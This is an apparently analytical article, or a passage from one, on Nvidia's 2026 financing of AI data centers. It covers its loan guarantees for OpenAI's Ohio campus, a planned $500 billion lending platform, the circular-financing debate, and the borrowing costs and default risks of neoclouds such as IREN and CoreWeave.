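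The $105 billion cap works out to $24.7 billion per gigawatt of IT load. The Foxconn and Goldman Sachs estimates imply $15 billion to $17.5 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computers. If those estimates count total power, adjusting them for the campus's ratio of 10 GW of total power to 8 GW of IT load raises them to about $19 billion to $22 billion. So the cap seems large enough to cover most or all of the cost of the buildings and power equipment, but it does not cover the chips.

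Nvidia is unlikely ever to owe the full $105 billion at once, because its exposure rises as SB Energy completes each phase and should fall over that phase's 20-year lease. For illustration, assume that SB Energy finishes one of nine equal phases every year from 2028 and that each guarantee shrinks evenly:

| Year | Phases completed | Nvidia's maximum exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 1 | $12 billion |
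| 2032 | 5 | $53 billion |
| 2036 | 9 | $84 billion |
| 2042 | 9 | $53 billion |
| 2048 | 9 | $21 billion |
| 2056 | 9 | $0 |

If SB Energy finished a phase every six months instead, the exposure would peak at about $95 billion in 2032. The exposure is still zero in December 2026, assuming no lease has started early.

The guarantees could also end much sooner. They terminate if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, though Nvidia did not specify the required rating in its description of the deal. Nvidia may never pay anything if OpenAI becomes solidly profitable in the early 2030s. But if OpenAI struggles, it won't get the rating, and the guarantees will stay in force when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

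### How $250 billion became $105 billion

In late July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the whole 10 GW campus, plus $350 billion of financing for chips. In August, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the initial commitment had fallen from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The signed cap of $105 billion is within that lower limit, so both figures seem to reflect the same reduction.

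The smaller amount mostly reflects a smaller first stage. Divided by 10 GW, the July proposal came to $25 billion per gigawatt, about the same as the $24.7 billion in the signed deal. Divided by the 8 GW of IT load, it came to $31 billion, which would mean Nvidia also reduced its support per gigawatt by about a fifth. At the signed rate, guaranteeing the rest of OpenAI's capacity would add about $93 billion and bring the total to $198 billion.

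The reduction still matters because, under the signed deal, Nvidia can see how OpenAI does before deciding whether to guarantee more. Lilly (2026) is right to call it a restructuring in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

The July reports had also worried investors. The annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to an investor quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Their concern may have encouraged Nvidia to commit to less, though a staged guarantee also makes sense for a campus that will take years to build.

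The August guarantees exclude the $350 billion for chips, so OpenAI or someone else still has to finance the computers. That amount is close to the $320 billion that 8 GW of Vera Rubin systems would cost based on Nvidia's figure, so the original proposal seems to have covered nearly everything on the campus.

### The $500 billion plan

On August 10, a week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia announced a plan to find outside money for costs like these. Nvidia (2026) said it would work with six large investment or banking firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) to set up financing platforms that would mobilize more than $500 billion "over time". Huang, then still chief executive, approached only these six firms and none turned him down, according to Gillespie (2026).

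The platforms would lend to qualifying AI developers, enterprises and neoclouds, with computing equipment as collateral. Nvidia would introduce the borrowers, but each firm would run its own platform and decide which deals to finance. Borrowers would have to use designs that Nvidia specifies. Rigsby explains in *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push* that another operator could then take over a site after a default, which would help lenders recover their money.

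In *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*, Nvidia contrasts this with the usual practice of financing data centers one at a time. A lender that has already studied a standard design should be able to approve the next loan for it faster. Huang also argued that lenders can rely on Nvidia's chips as collateral because many customers can use them and software updates extend their useful life. He was describing his own product, but Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) agrees that older Nvidia chips have held some value as collateral. It adds that the plan depends on no AI company finding a vastly more efficient way to do the same work.

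If the platforms covered the full cost of construction, at $45 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the plan's $500 billion would build 8 to 11 GW. If they instead lent only the usual 70 to 80 percent of the price of Nvidia's systems, the same amount would support about 16 to 18 GW.

Nvidia also expects to earn long-term revenue from the platforms, tied to how much customers use the equipment. It did not explain in the announcement how it would collect that revenue. It could take a share of the rent, as in its AI cloud agreements.

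### Whether any of the plan is binding

The six firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, which set out what the parties hope to agree on, and the plan still depended on final agreements. The $500 billion was a target for what the platforms might raise, and nobody had yet committed that amount. Rigsby lists interest rates, borrowers and timelines among the matters still open.

Nvidia promised customers "attractive rates" from lenders who would judge the risks independently. Those aims may conflict, because an independent lender will normally charge a weak borrower more unless someone else takes on part of the risk. The law firm BCLP (2026) lists the true source of repayment as an open question. It could be the project's income, lease payments, the leftover value of the equipment or support from a company such as Nvidia.

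Some reports claimed that Nvidia would provide a 25% backstop, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. The August 10 announcement does not promise one, and INDmoney, an investment site, advised readers to wait for binding agreements before treating the backstop as a general feature of the plan.

Nvidia's later disclosures also make it unlikely that the company has agreed to a large backstop so far. A guarantee of 25% of $500 billion would be $125 billion, more than the $118 billion ceiling on all of Nvidia's guarantees in October. The Ohio guarantees and the $3.5 billion for neoclouds leave only about $9.5 billion of that ceiling. Even if all of it supported the new platforms, it would cover 25% of only $38 billion in loans. Nvidia could still agree to a backstop in a final contract, or take the first losses in another way, such as by buying shares in the platforms.

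When Nvidia (2026) reported its July-quarter results on August 26, the platforms still needed final agreements. The Ohio guarantees are the largest binding commitment that Nvidia is known to have signed since August 10. Nvidia's October guarantee total does not show whether any of the six firms has since signed a final agreement, because a platform that lends without Nvidia's guarantee would not add to that total.

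### Nvidia's stakes in infrastructure financiers

Roytburg (2026) notes that the $500 billion would come largely from third-party investors, which limits Nvidia's own risk. But Nvidia already owns part of some companies that finance data centers. KKR's leaders described Nvidia as a founding investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure, and BlackRock's chief executive mentioned an existing relationship with Nvidia through the AI Infrastructure Partnership.

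By July, Nvidia had invested $3.3 billion in infrastructure financiers that it does not name, though Helix may be one of them. It calculated that it could lose at most $4.7 billion on some or all of these firms, including money it had promised but not yet paid. It therefore had yet to pay at least $1.4 billion of that amount.

Nvidia concluded that it does not control these financiers in the accounting sense, so it keeps their assets and debts off its balance sheet. If one fails, Nvidia can lose its investment but does not have to repay the financier's loans unless it has guaranteed them.

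If equity covers 20 to 30 percent of a project's cost and loans cover the rest, $4.7 billion would support $16 billion to $24 billion of data centers and equipment, or 3 to 5 percent of the $500 billion target.

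## Whether the financing inflates demand for Nvidia's chips

Critics call these arrangements circular financing because Nvidia's money or credit helps a company buy Nvidia's chips, and investors then take the sale as evidence of demand. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, says in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) that this support makes it harder to judge how strong demand for the chips would be without it.

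Demand for Nvidia's chips could look strong at every stage and still depend on Nvidia's support, even if no one is lying. A neocloud that could not borrow on its own gets a loan because Nvidia has bought its shares, guaranteed its rent or promised to rent its capacity. It spends the loan on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports the full price on delivery, while any cost of its support appears years later, if at all. The neocloud's customers may be spending Nvidia's money too, since Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and is a customer of IREN. Rising sales then lift share prices, which helps all these companies raise money for more chips.

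In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, also questioned how the company chose the borrowers it backed and how it valued the guarantees, according to press reports that Estrada cites. The SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but this is weak evidence that the financing inflates demand, because reporters have not established what the investigation is about, and Nvidia's accounting for sales in Singapore has also drawn scrutiny. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

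Nvidia replies that the demand is real. In an August article quoted in Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, Huang wrote that many AI companies and neoclouds have demand for computing but can't get financing at the scale or cost they need. Fortune reported that Kress responded to talk of an AI bubble on the August earnings call by pointing to growth beyond the hyperscalers. But these other customers are also the ones most likely to need Nvidia's financial help, so both sides can cite their growth as evidence.

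Nvidia's defenders can also point out, correctly, that the cash it invests is small compared with what its customers spend, but cash is only part of the financing.

### Following $2 billion to Nvidia's revenue

Suppose Nvidia buys $2 billion of new shares in a neocloud that already has a building with power. The neocloud spends all the money on chips, and lenders cover 75% of the price:

1. Nvidia pays the neocloud $2 billion and receives shares.
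2. The neocloud borrows $6 billion and orders $8 billion of Nvidia systems.
3. Nvidia delivers the systems and reports $8 billion of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, it spends about $2 billion on making them and keeps $6 billion as gross profit.
4. The neocloud rents out the chips and repays its lenders from the rent.

Nvidia ends up with $4 billion more cash than it started with, before tax and operating expenses, and it still owns the shares. Nvidia supplied a quarter of the $8 billion and lenders supplied the rest, but they would probably have refused to lend without the neocloud's $2 billion of equity.

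Nvidia can normally report the full $8 billion as revenue. US accounting rules require a company that pays a customer to deduct the payment from revenue, unless it gets something of equal value in return. Nvidia gets shares in return, so it would have to make a deduction only if it overpaid for them.

The last step, renting the chips to customers, determines whether the demand was real. At Goldman Sachs's price of $80,500 per Rubin chip, $8 billion buys about 100,000 chips. Repaying $6 billion over five years at 5.9% to 10% interest would cost $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion a year, or about $1.60 to $1.80 per chip per hour. The neocloud also has to pay for the building, power and staff. The older GB300 chip rents for about $4 an hour on a six-year contract, so the neocloud can cover its costs if it finds enough customers, but Nvidia will already have reported its $8 billion in sales even if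 it doesn't.

None of that $8 billion is extra demand if other investors would have bought the neocloud's shares on similar terms. If the neocloud could not have raised the money elsewhere, the whole order depends on Nvidia's investment. Even then, Nvidia might not sell more chips in total this year, because it cannot make enough to meet demand and another customer would probably have bought those 100,000 chips.

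In 2026 the financing has probably changed who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. It is more likely to inflate orders and forecasts for later years, when supply may have caught up with demand. Nvidia uses those forecasts to decide how much to order from its own suppliers.

### Why the effect must come through borrowing

Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares covers less than 1% of the cost of the 5 GW of capacity that CoreWeave plans to build. Even if lenders covered 75% of that cost, CoreWeave would need $56 billion to $75 billion of equity, and Nvidia's money would be about 3% of that. A purchase this size cannot inflate demand much unless it leads others to put in far more.

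Guarantees and rental promises can have a larger effect because they require little or no cash upfront. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantees of up to $105 billion could help it sell $170 billion of systems. But the first phase is not due until 2028, so the guarantees account for none of Nvidia's revenue so far.

The $36 billion of AI cloud agreements is the most important support for neoclouds. Nvidia would rent roughly 700 MW under them in their largest year. Filling the sites concerned would take about $28 billion of Vera Rubin systems if Nvidia has promised to rent all their capacity, or $70 billion if it has promised to rent only 40% of each site. Nvidia's data center sales to customers other than hyperscalers are running at about $190 billion a year, so the agreements could support sales equal to 15% to 37% of that annual total. Those sales would be spread over more than one year, and some of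 the neoclouds could have borrowed without Nvidia. Even so, the agreements could support far more sales than $2 billion of shares could.

Stratechery argues that Nvidia's backing is "in a certain sense, a price cut", because it lowers the cost of capital for companies that build with Nvidia chips and puts Nvidia's profits at risk. The article refers to the unconfirmed 25% backstop, but the argument applies to any guarantee.

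In the lease example, Nvidia's guarantee reduced the landlord's loan payments on the 100 MW data center by about $35 million a year. Over 15 years, that saving has a present value of about $270 million at a 10% discount rate. If the landlord passed all of it on through lower rent, the neocloud would in effect get 7% off the $4 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the building. Nvidia's real guarantees for neoclouds are worth less because they last only five to seven years.

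A 7% discount would win some extra orders. An ordinary discount reduces Nvidia's revenue immediately, while a guarantee leaves the reported price unchanged and costs Nvidia money only if the tenant defaults.

### Share purchases compared with revenue

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and earned $177.8 billion of revenue in the half-year to July 26 (NVIDIA, 2026). The spending equaled 24% of revenue, but that doesn't by itself show that Nvidia paid for nearly a quarter of its own sales.

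That conclusion is much too strong for neoclouds. At most about $9 billion, or 5% of Nvidia's revenue, went to publicly traded neoclouds, including CoreWeave. Nvidia does not disclose how much went to private ones. Much of the rest went to AI developers and suppliers.

Nvidia's investments in AI developers can still come back as chip sales. If OpenAI spends money from Nvidia on renting computers, the cloud company that owns them may buy more Nvidia chips. The 24% overstates the neocloud part of the loop, but even if that part is small, Nvidia's investments as a whole could still inflate demand. The ratio also leaves out the money the recipients borrowed.

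It has fallen a long way since the spring:

| Quarter ended | Share purchases | Revenue | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 26 | $26.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 33% |
| July 26 | $15.8 billion | $96.2 billion | 16% |
| October 25 | $15.7 billion | $115.8 billion | 14% |

Revenue grew by $34 billion between the first and last of these quarters, while share purchases fell by $11 billion. If Nvidia's cash investments alone were driving its growth, the two should have risen together. But a company may take several quarters to turn an investment into a chip order, so some of the money invested in April could have paid for later sales.

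### Receivables and payment terms

Nvidia can also lend to customers by letting them pay later. It records the unpaid bills as receivables, which analysts watch closely because a seller can increase its revenue by giving buyers more time to pay.

Nvidia's receivables rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July. Almost all of the increase came in the July quarter, when receivables grew by $22.3 billion, or 55%, while revenue grew by 18%. Nvidia's profit rose slightly that quarter, but its operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion, mostly because of the growth in receivables.

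The investor Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, calculates that Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days, after two years between 43 and 46. In his view, a steady or lower figure the next quarter would mean the increase was a one-time change, while a higher one would mean Nvidia was extending more credit to buyers that could not pay for their own growth.

Nvidia's receivables climbed to $81 billion in October, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-prepared summary of Nvidia's filings. That is about 64 days of sales.

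But the second half of Tunguz's test depends on which customers got extra time to pay. Kress said the longer terms went to "certain investment-grade customers" with large agreements covering several quarters. Insider likewise attributes the October increase to longer terms for reliable customers and to the launch of Rubin. Judging by the yield on its unsecured bonds, CoreWeave is not an investment-grade borrower. If Kress's explanation is right, most of the new credit went to companies that did not need Nvidia's help to borrow.

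Nvidia's longer payment terms add up to a lot of credit but save customers little. If customers had still paid within 45 days on average, receivables would have been about $57 billion in October, so the longer terms amount to roughly $24 billion of extra credit, more than Nvidia spent on shares in the quarter. But at 5% interest, 19 more days to pay is worth only about a quarter of a percent of the price. Even if Nvidia gave all the extra time to a quarter of its sales, those buyers would save about 1%, too little to persuade many companies to buy a data center full of chips.

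The extra time helps more with cash flow. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. A customer that works this fast can start earning money from its chips before it pays for them. The receivables would be much more worrying if Nvidia offered the same terms to weak neoclouds, but its published figures do not break down receivables by type of customer.

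### Which customers are growing

If the financing were driving Nvidia's sales, customers outside the hyperscalers should be growing faster. In the July quarter they were. S&P Global (2026) and secwatch.observer give sales for the two latest quarters, and the growth rates that Kress announced in August imply the April figures:

| Quarter | Hyperscalers | Other data center customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
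| April | about $43 billion | about $32 billion |
| July | $48.7 billion (up 13%) | $40.3 billion (up 25%) |
| October | $60.1 billion (up 23%) | $47.5 billion (up 18%) |

The second group contributed about $8 billion of the $14 billion increase in data center revenue in the July quarter. Tunguz wrote that neoclouds had contributed most of the increase for the first time, a slight overstatement because the group is not all neoclouds.

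The pattern reversed in October, when hyperscalers accounted for about $11 billion of the nearly $19 billion increase. Even in July, the other customers' spending was 4.1% below analysts' expectations, while hyperscalers' spending was 11.7% above, according to S&P Global. One quarter of faster growth among the other customers is weak evidence that Nvidia needs to provide financing to increase its sales.

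The full-year figures are more favorable to the critics. Sales to the other customers grew 195% in the year to October, while the totals imply growth of about 71% for hyperscalers. The other customers' share of data center revenue rose from roughly 31% to 44%. Nvidia's financing of neoclouds grew over the same period, but so did the number of AI start-ups and government projects that needed computing power, and the sales data do not show how much of the growth came from each.

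Sales to neoclouds and hyperscalers do not correspond exactly to financed and unfinanced demand. IREN's purchases for its Microsoft contract count as sales to a neocloud, although the money behind them comes from a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers also increasingly rely on borrowed money. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $194 billion of debt between January and July 7, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Stratechery. This borrowing is not circular, because Nvidia does not arrange it, but lenders could still stop providing it.

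### Rental prices and the use of installed chips

Sales figures show only that someone bought the chips. Neoclouds' prices and how much their machines are used are better evidence of demand. If financing had put far more chips into data centers than customers wanted, neoclouds would be cutting their prices and some of the machines would be idle.

In 2026, by contrast, Kress said customers left no installed chips idle, while IREN was raising its prices and collecting large prepayments from some customers. Kress and IREN both benefit from reports of strong demand, but a large prepayment is hard to explain unless the customer badly wants the chips.

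Google is a useful comparison because it designs its own AI chips and does not depend on Nvidia's credit. Stratechery reports that Google Cloud's revenue was growing 82% a year by mid-2026, up from 32% a year earlier, and that its profit margin had risen from 21% to 36%. Google was still renting capacity from other companies to serve some very large customers. One of those customers was almost certainly Anthropic, according to the same article. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, so this demand is not completely independent of Nvidia's money. But Nvidia's financing of neoclouds can't explain why Google, which has its own chips, ran short of them.

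High rents in 2026 are good evidence that customers want the chips already installed, but much weaker evidence that they will want the ones neoclouds are ordering for 2028. If the first year of a six-year GB300 rental at $4 an hour is worth the one-year price of $6.75, the other five must average about $3.45. Some of that drop occurs because chips lose value as newer ones appear, and some probably reflects an expectation that the shortage will ease.

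GPU rents also don't show where customers get their money. A start-up spending its investors' cash pushes up rents just as a profitable company does, and Nvidia is sometimes one of those investors. Ruling out circular demand at this last step would require comparing what AI developers earn from their own customers with what they spend on computing.

### The telecom boom around 2000

The usual comparison is with makers of telephone and internet equipment during the dot-com boom. Lucent, Nortel and others lent money to new network operators, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Many of these operators were building for traffic that had not yet arrived. When investors stopped funding them, they defaulted, and the manufacturers lost the loans and the customers.

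Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a young American operator, are an extreme example of circular financing. Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network, and Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. US courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report more revenue. Nobody has produced comparable evidence against Nvidia, which has little reason to force chips on unwilling buyers during a shortage.

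Like the young companies Lucent financed, neoclouds borrow heavily to buy equipment before they have earned much from it. Nvidia's rivals also offer customers financial support, as Lucent's did. Lucent sold to large, established phone companies as well, but they cut their spending after the crash, so Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers offer less protection than they seem to.

The biggest difference is that neoclouds in 2026 are renting out nearly all their equipment, whereas much of the fiber that operators laid in the late 1990s carried no traffic for years. Lucent also often made the loans itself, while Nvidia mostly leaves the lending to others, so a neocloud usually has to convince at least one independent lender. That check is weaker when Nvidia guarantees the payments, because the lender has less reason to care whether the neocloud succeeds. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent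 was. Its support for neoclouds would total about $67 billion on the July figures if every commitment came due, which is roughly what it earned in the October quarter.

Neoclouds are also in a worse position because GPUs lose their value sooner than fiber does. Fiber can last for decades, so a later owner could wait for internet traffic to grow. A neocloud with too many GPUs has perhaps five or six years before they are worth very little.

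Stratechery draws an earlier comparison, to the American railroads. In 1870 the banker Jay Cooke agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway in return for a 12% commission and shares in the railroad. Between bond sales he funded construction with his bank's deposits, and when bond buyers disappeared in 1873, the bank failed. Cooke is a poor match for Nvidia as a supplier, because he financed the railroad but had no rails to sell it. But the Northern Pacific did finish its line, after several bankruptcies, and the company that absorbed it still runs trains. Demand for the railroad turned out to be real, but people who had invested too early still lost money.

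## How the support affects borrowing and who bears the losses

IREN borrowed at about 6% in May 2026 and at 9% in August. Both loans paid for Nvidia chips, but Microsoft's contract backed the May loan, while the August loan relied on customers with weaker credit. By November, IREN had not borrowed against its contract with Nvidia.

### How lenders price a loan for chips

A lender starts with the customer's credit. If Meta has promised to pay for a set of chips for five years, a loan to buy them is nearly as safe as a loan to Meta, provided the neocloud gets the chips running and keeps them online. The lender charges extra interest for the risk that it won't. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of its $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's contract, when Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5.0%. Nishball and colleagues interpret the 0.9-percentage-point difference as the price of the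 risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver.

To decide how much to lend, banks mostly look at the debt service coverage ratio:

cash the project earns after running costs ÷ interest and principal due in the same period

For chips covered by one of Nvidia's price floors, banks want the neocloud's cash to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, especially in the early years. They calculate this ratio as if Nvidia were the only customer. At 1.3, the cash can fall by 23% before the neocloud can no longer make its payments.

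These floors can be much lower than market rents. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, which they place toward the low end, the floor starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36 over six years. Such a floor protects lenders far more than shareholders, because a neocloud that had to rent everything to Nvidia at those prices could still repay its debt, but its shareholders would earn nothing or lose a little.

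Nvidia has a very strong credit rating (AA/Aa2), but Nishball and colleagues expected the first loans backed by its floors to cost more than the 5.9% typical of loans backed by a hyperscaler, and less than the 10% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Most lenders had not yet financed a neocloud with many short-term customers.

### IREN's loan against the Microsoft contract

In May, an IREN subsidiary that holds the Microsoft contract arranged to borrow $3.6 billion, made up of $2.1 billion of notes at 5.96% and a $1.5 billion term loan at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. Nishball and colleagues give the same margin for hyperscaler-backed loans in general. IREN was much smaller than CoreWeave and had hardly any AI revenue, yet it paid almost the same rate, which is good evidence that lenders based the rate mainly on the customer's creditworthiness.

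If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take its GPUs, its shares and the payments from Microsoft. IREN guarantees only part of the debt. It also guarantees the work of the company that manages the GPUs, and it must cover any shortfall if Microsoft rejects or cancels part of the service and IREN can't recover enough by renting the chips to someone else or selling them. If Microsoft ended the contract, IREN's shareholders would therefore lose money before the lenders did.

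The subsidiary must keep its coverage ratio above 1.05, and IREN can fix a breach by adding equity. This minimum applies to an existing loan, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.3 that banks look for when deciding how much to lend. The term loan also has earlier repayment triggers, including a ratio below 1.10 for six months in a row.

In the autumn, Microsoft requested the network upgrade that delayed Horizon 1, which tested these arrangements slightly. Roberts said on the November results call that IREN would pay no penalty and that the extra cost was trivial, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). But the lenders' margin is meant for this kind of delay.

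### The August loan at 9%

Blue Owl (2026), an asset manager, announced on August 28 that its funds had led a $2.4 billion financing for IREN. The bond manager PIMCO also took part. Half the money is a term loan and half is notes, both with senior claims on collateral. IREN can draw the money in stages as it buys Blackwell Ultra GPUs for its Mackenzie site in British Columbia.

Neither the Microsoft contract nor the Nvidia contract secures this debt. Both are for computing at Childress in Texas, while IREN says the new money supports "non-investment grade customer deployments" and has not named the customers. In 金融界's *Blue Owl(OWL.US)联手PIMCO，为IREN(IREN.US)量身定制24亿美元GPU融资* (2026), Blue Owl executive Kurt Tenenbaum described the deal as a mix of equipment finance for GPUs and direct lending to IREN. The lenders are therefore relying on the chips, on a group of less creditworthy customers and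 on IREN itself.

| Borrowing | Rate | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, fixed-rate part of $8.5 billion loan | 5.9% | Contract with Meta |
| IREN, $3.6 billion, May 2026 | 6.0% on average | Contract with Microsoft |
| IREN, $2.4 billion, August 2026 | 9.0% | GPUs, weaker customers and IREN |
| CoreWeave, unsecured five-year bonds | About 10% | CoreWeave alone |

The gap of three percentage points between IREN's two loans costs $72 million a year on $2.4 billion. It is only a rough measure of the value of Microsoft's name, because the loans differ in other ways. The August lenders financed 90% of the cost of the GPUs, whereas the May term loan lets lenders demand early repayment if debt exceeds 65% of cost. Lenders normally charge more for financing a larger share. But the August lenders get their money back sooner, and many of IREN's recent customers were paying part of the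 GPU cost in advance, both of which should have lowered the rate.

The shorter term probably matters more to IREN than the interest rate. The August debt lasts two and a half years from the date IREN draws it, while the Microsoft-backed debt runs to the end of 2031. Repaying $2.4 billion in equal installments would cost IREN almost $1.1 billion a year over two and a half years at 9%, compared with about $560 million a year over five years at 6%. IREN says its recent three-year contracts earn back the cost of the GPUs in about two years, so it can afford the faster schedule as long as those customers pay. If most of the debt instead falls due at the end, IREN will need the money when the chips are no longer new.

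### What a contract with Nvidia adds

IREN plans to borrow against both its Nvidia contract and a contract with an AI developer it calls a leading lab to finance the air-cooled GPUs at Childress. If the Nvidia contract lowered the interest rate by the same three percentage points, IREN would save $30 million a year for every $1 billion it borrowed. The saving may be smaller because lenders will also have to judge the lab's credit.

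The Nvidia contract already makes IREN look safer. In November, it made up 17% of IREN's backlog, and Microsoft's contract made up 47%. IREN says about two-thirds of the backlog comes from investment-grade customers.

Nvidia's support did not protect IREN from a bad market. In August, IREN forecast that it would spend as much as $30 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2027. On November 5, it told investors that it now planned to spend about $20 billion, including about $5 billion already spent since July. Roberts attributed the cut entirely to the financial markets and said demand had never been stronger. About $6 billion of the remaining $15 billion still had no funding.

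Raising that $6 billion by selling new shares would heavily dilute IREN's existing shareholders. IREN's shares fell 17% that day to $18.03, according to 金融界, after Reuters reported that Microsoft was examining neocloud projects more closely. At that price, IREN would have to sell more than 330 million new shares, on top of the roughly 400 million implied by its quarterly loss of $263 million, or 66 cents a share. IREN instead listed $12 billion to $15 billion of possible funding that excludes new shares and convertible notes.

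Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares doesn't help here either. The shares would have to nearly quadruple to reach the $70 exercise price. Even assuming the right vests in full, its Black–Scholes value is about $105 million, down from $845 million in May, using the same 60% volatility as before and the four and a half years remaining. Nvidia has lost most of the right's value but no cash, and IREN still doesn't have the $2.1 billion that Nvidia would pay to exercise it.

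### CoreWeave's larger debts

*'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had $35 billion of debt at the end of June. Its recent interest bill of $640 million a quarter is roughly 7% of that debt a year. This is between its two borrowing rates, as expected, because it borrows both against customers' contracts and on its own credit.

CoreWeave was already making a small operating loss, so it has little room for higher interest rates. Each extra percentage point on $35 billion of debt would cost $350 million a year. The increase would come gradually, because fixed-rate debt keeps its rate until it matures, but CoreWeave would pay the higher rates on the new debt it needs for every new site. A customer like Meta can hold down borrowing costs for one project, but this doesn't make the rest of CoreWeave's debt safer. It can make the unsecured bonds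 riskier, because the project's lenders have the first claim on its chips and revenue.

IREN's noteholders are in a similar position. Most of its $10.2 billion of debt is low-interest convertible notes that fall due mainly in 2032 or later. With the shares so low, few holders would want to convert. IREN also has $6 billion of data centers that it has not pledged as collateral, and it wants to borrow against those that serve Microsoft. The new lenders would then have a claim on those data centers ahead of the noteholders.

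### How losses would spread from one neocloud

Suppose a neocloud buys 12,500 Nvidia chips for $1 billion and installs them in a rented building. Lenders provide $750 million for five years at 8%. Shareholders, including Nvidia with $50 million, supply the other $250 million plus $60 million held in escrow for the landlord. Nvidia also guarantees the lease. Rent is $60 million a year, and power, staff and other running costs are $65 million.

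At $4 an hour, with every chip in use, the neocloud takes in $438 million a year. It has $313 million left after running costs and owes its lenders $182 million, so its coverage ratio is 1.7. It puts the surplus into a second site. Two years later, the market price falls to $2.50:

1. Nothing happens at first to customers on take-or-pay contracts. As those contracts end, revenue drops to $274 million and the coverage ratio to 0.8. The neocloud is now about $34 million a year short.
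2. It tries to sell shares to fill the gap, but investors can see the falling rents too. Its stock collapses and nobody buys.
3. It misses a loan payment. It still owes $485 million, and the lenders take the chips. If these sell for $350 million, the lenders lose $135 million.
4. It stops paying rent. The landlord uses the escrow for one year and Nvidia's guarantee for the next, and then finds another tenant.

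| Who loses | With Nvidia's lease guarantee | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other shareholders | $260 million | $260 million |
| Nvidia, as a shareholder | $50 million | $50 million |
| Lenders on the chips | $135 million | $135 million |
| Landlord | $0 | $60 million |
| Nvidia, as guarantor | $60 million | $0 |

The table leaves out the second site, which the shareholders probably lose as well, and Nvidia's largest loss, which is the profit on future chip sales to the neocloud. If the neocloud had been planning to buy another $1 billion of chips, Nvidia loses about $750 million of gross profit, nearly seven times what it loses on the shares and the guarantee combined. Another customer would buy those chips in a shortage, but perhaps nobody would in a slump.

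The lease guarantee does not help the lenders who financed the chips, but a price floor would. If Nvidia had promised to rent 40% of the chips at $4, the neocloud would take in $339 million a year and have a coverage ratio of about 1.2, so it would not default. Nvidia would overpay by $66 million a year, assuming it could use the computing capacity, but it would keep the neocloud as a customer, and its shares in the company would still have some value.

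Customers can lose money too. IREN said in November that new five-year contracts came with advance payments covering about 90% of the cost of the GPUs. A neocloud that gets that much cash upfront needs to borrow very little for chips. But if it fails before delivering the computing, the customers may have to seek repayment alongside its other creditors. How much they recover depends on what the contracts give them a claim to, and IREN has not published those terms.

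Because IREN owns its data centers, it has no landlord to pass losses to. If they stood empty, shareholders would bear the losses first, then the noteholders and anyone who lends against the buildings.

The example also assumes that only one neocloud fails. If several lenders sold repossessed chips at once, prices for used chips would fall. The example's $350 million resale value, which already assumes that buyers pay 35% of the original price, could be too high. Rents at the surviving neoclouds would also fall, and Nvidia would have to compete with cheap used chips when selling new ones.

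### Risks to the wider financial system

The Bank of England has warned that, as AI companies borrow more, a fall in their share prices could also cause losses for lenders and spread through the financial system.

Hyperscalers' bonds are less risky than neoclouds' because companies such as Microsoft can repay them from other businesses, which neoclouds lack. A pension fund that holds IREN's Microsoft-backed notes, CoreWeave's bonds and Nvidia's shares is less diversified than it may appear, because all three would lose value if companies wanted less computing.

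Neocloud borrowing could also become much larger. Nishball and colleagues forecast more than $7 trillion of AI debt of all kinds by 2029, which would make it second only to mortgages among US asset-backed debt markets. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, but the Bank's concern would be serious even if lending fell far short of $7 trillion.

### What changed when Huang left

Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 tested how much neoclouds depended on the company's support. In October, The Information had described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for companies that buy its chips. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because Nvidia can't create money in a crisis as a central bank can, and it would be losing chip sales just as its customers needed help.

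Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that neoclouds would be at risk "if the capital providers now say" Nvidia's guarantee is worth less than it was a week earlier. Fortune's headline left out the "if", and some accounts of the resignation call Kaiser an analyst and report him as saying that the guarantee had lost value.

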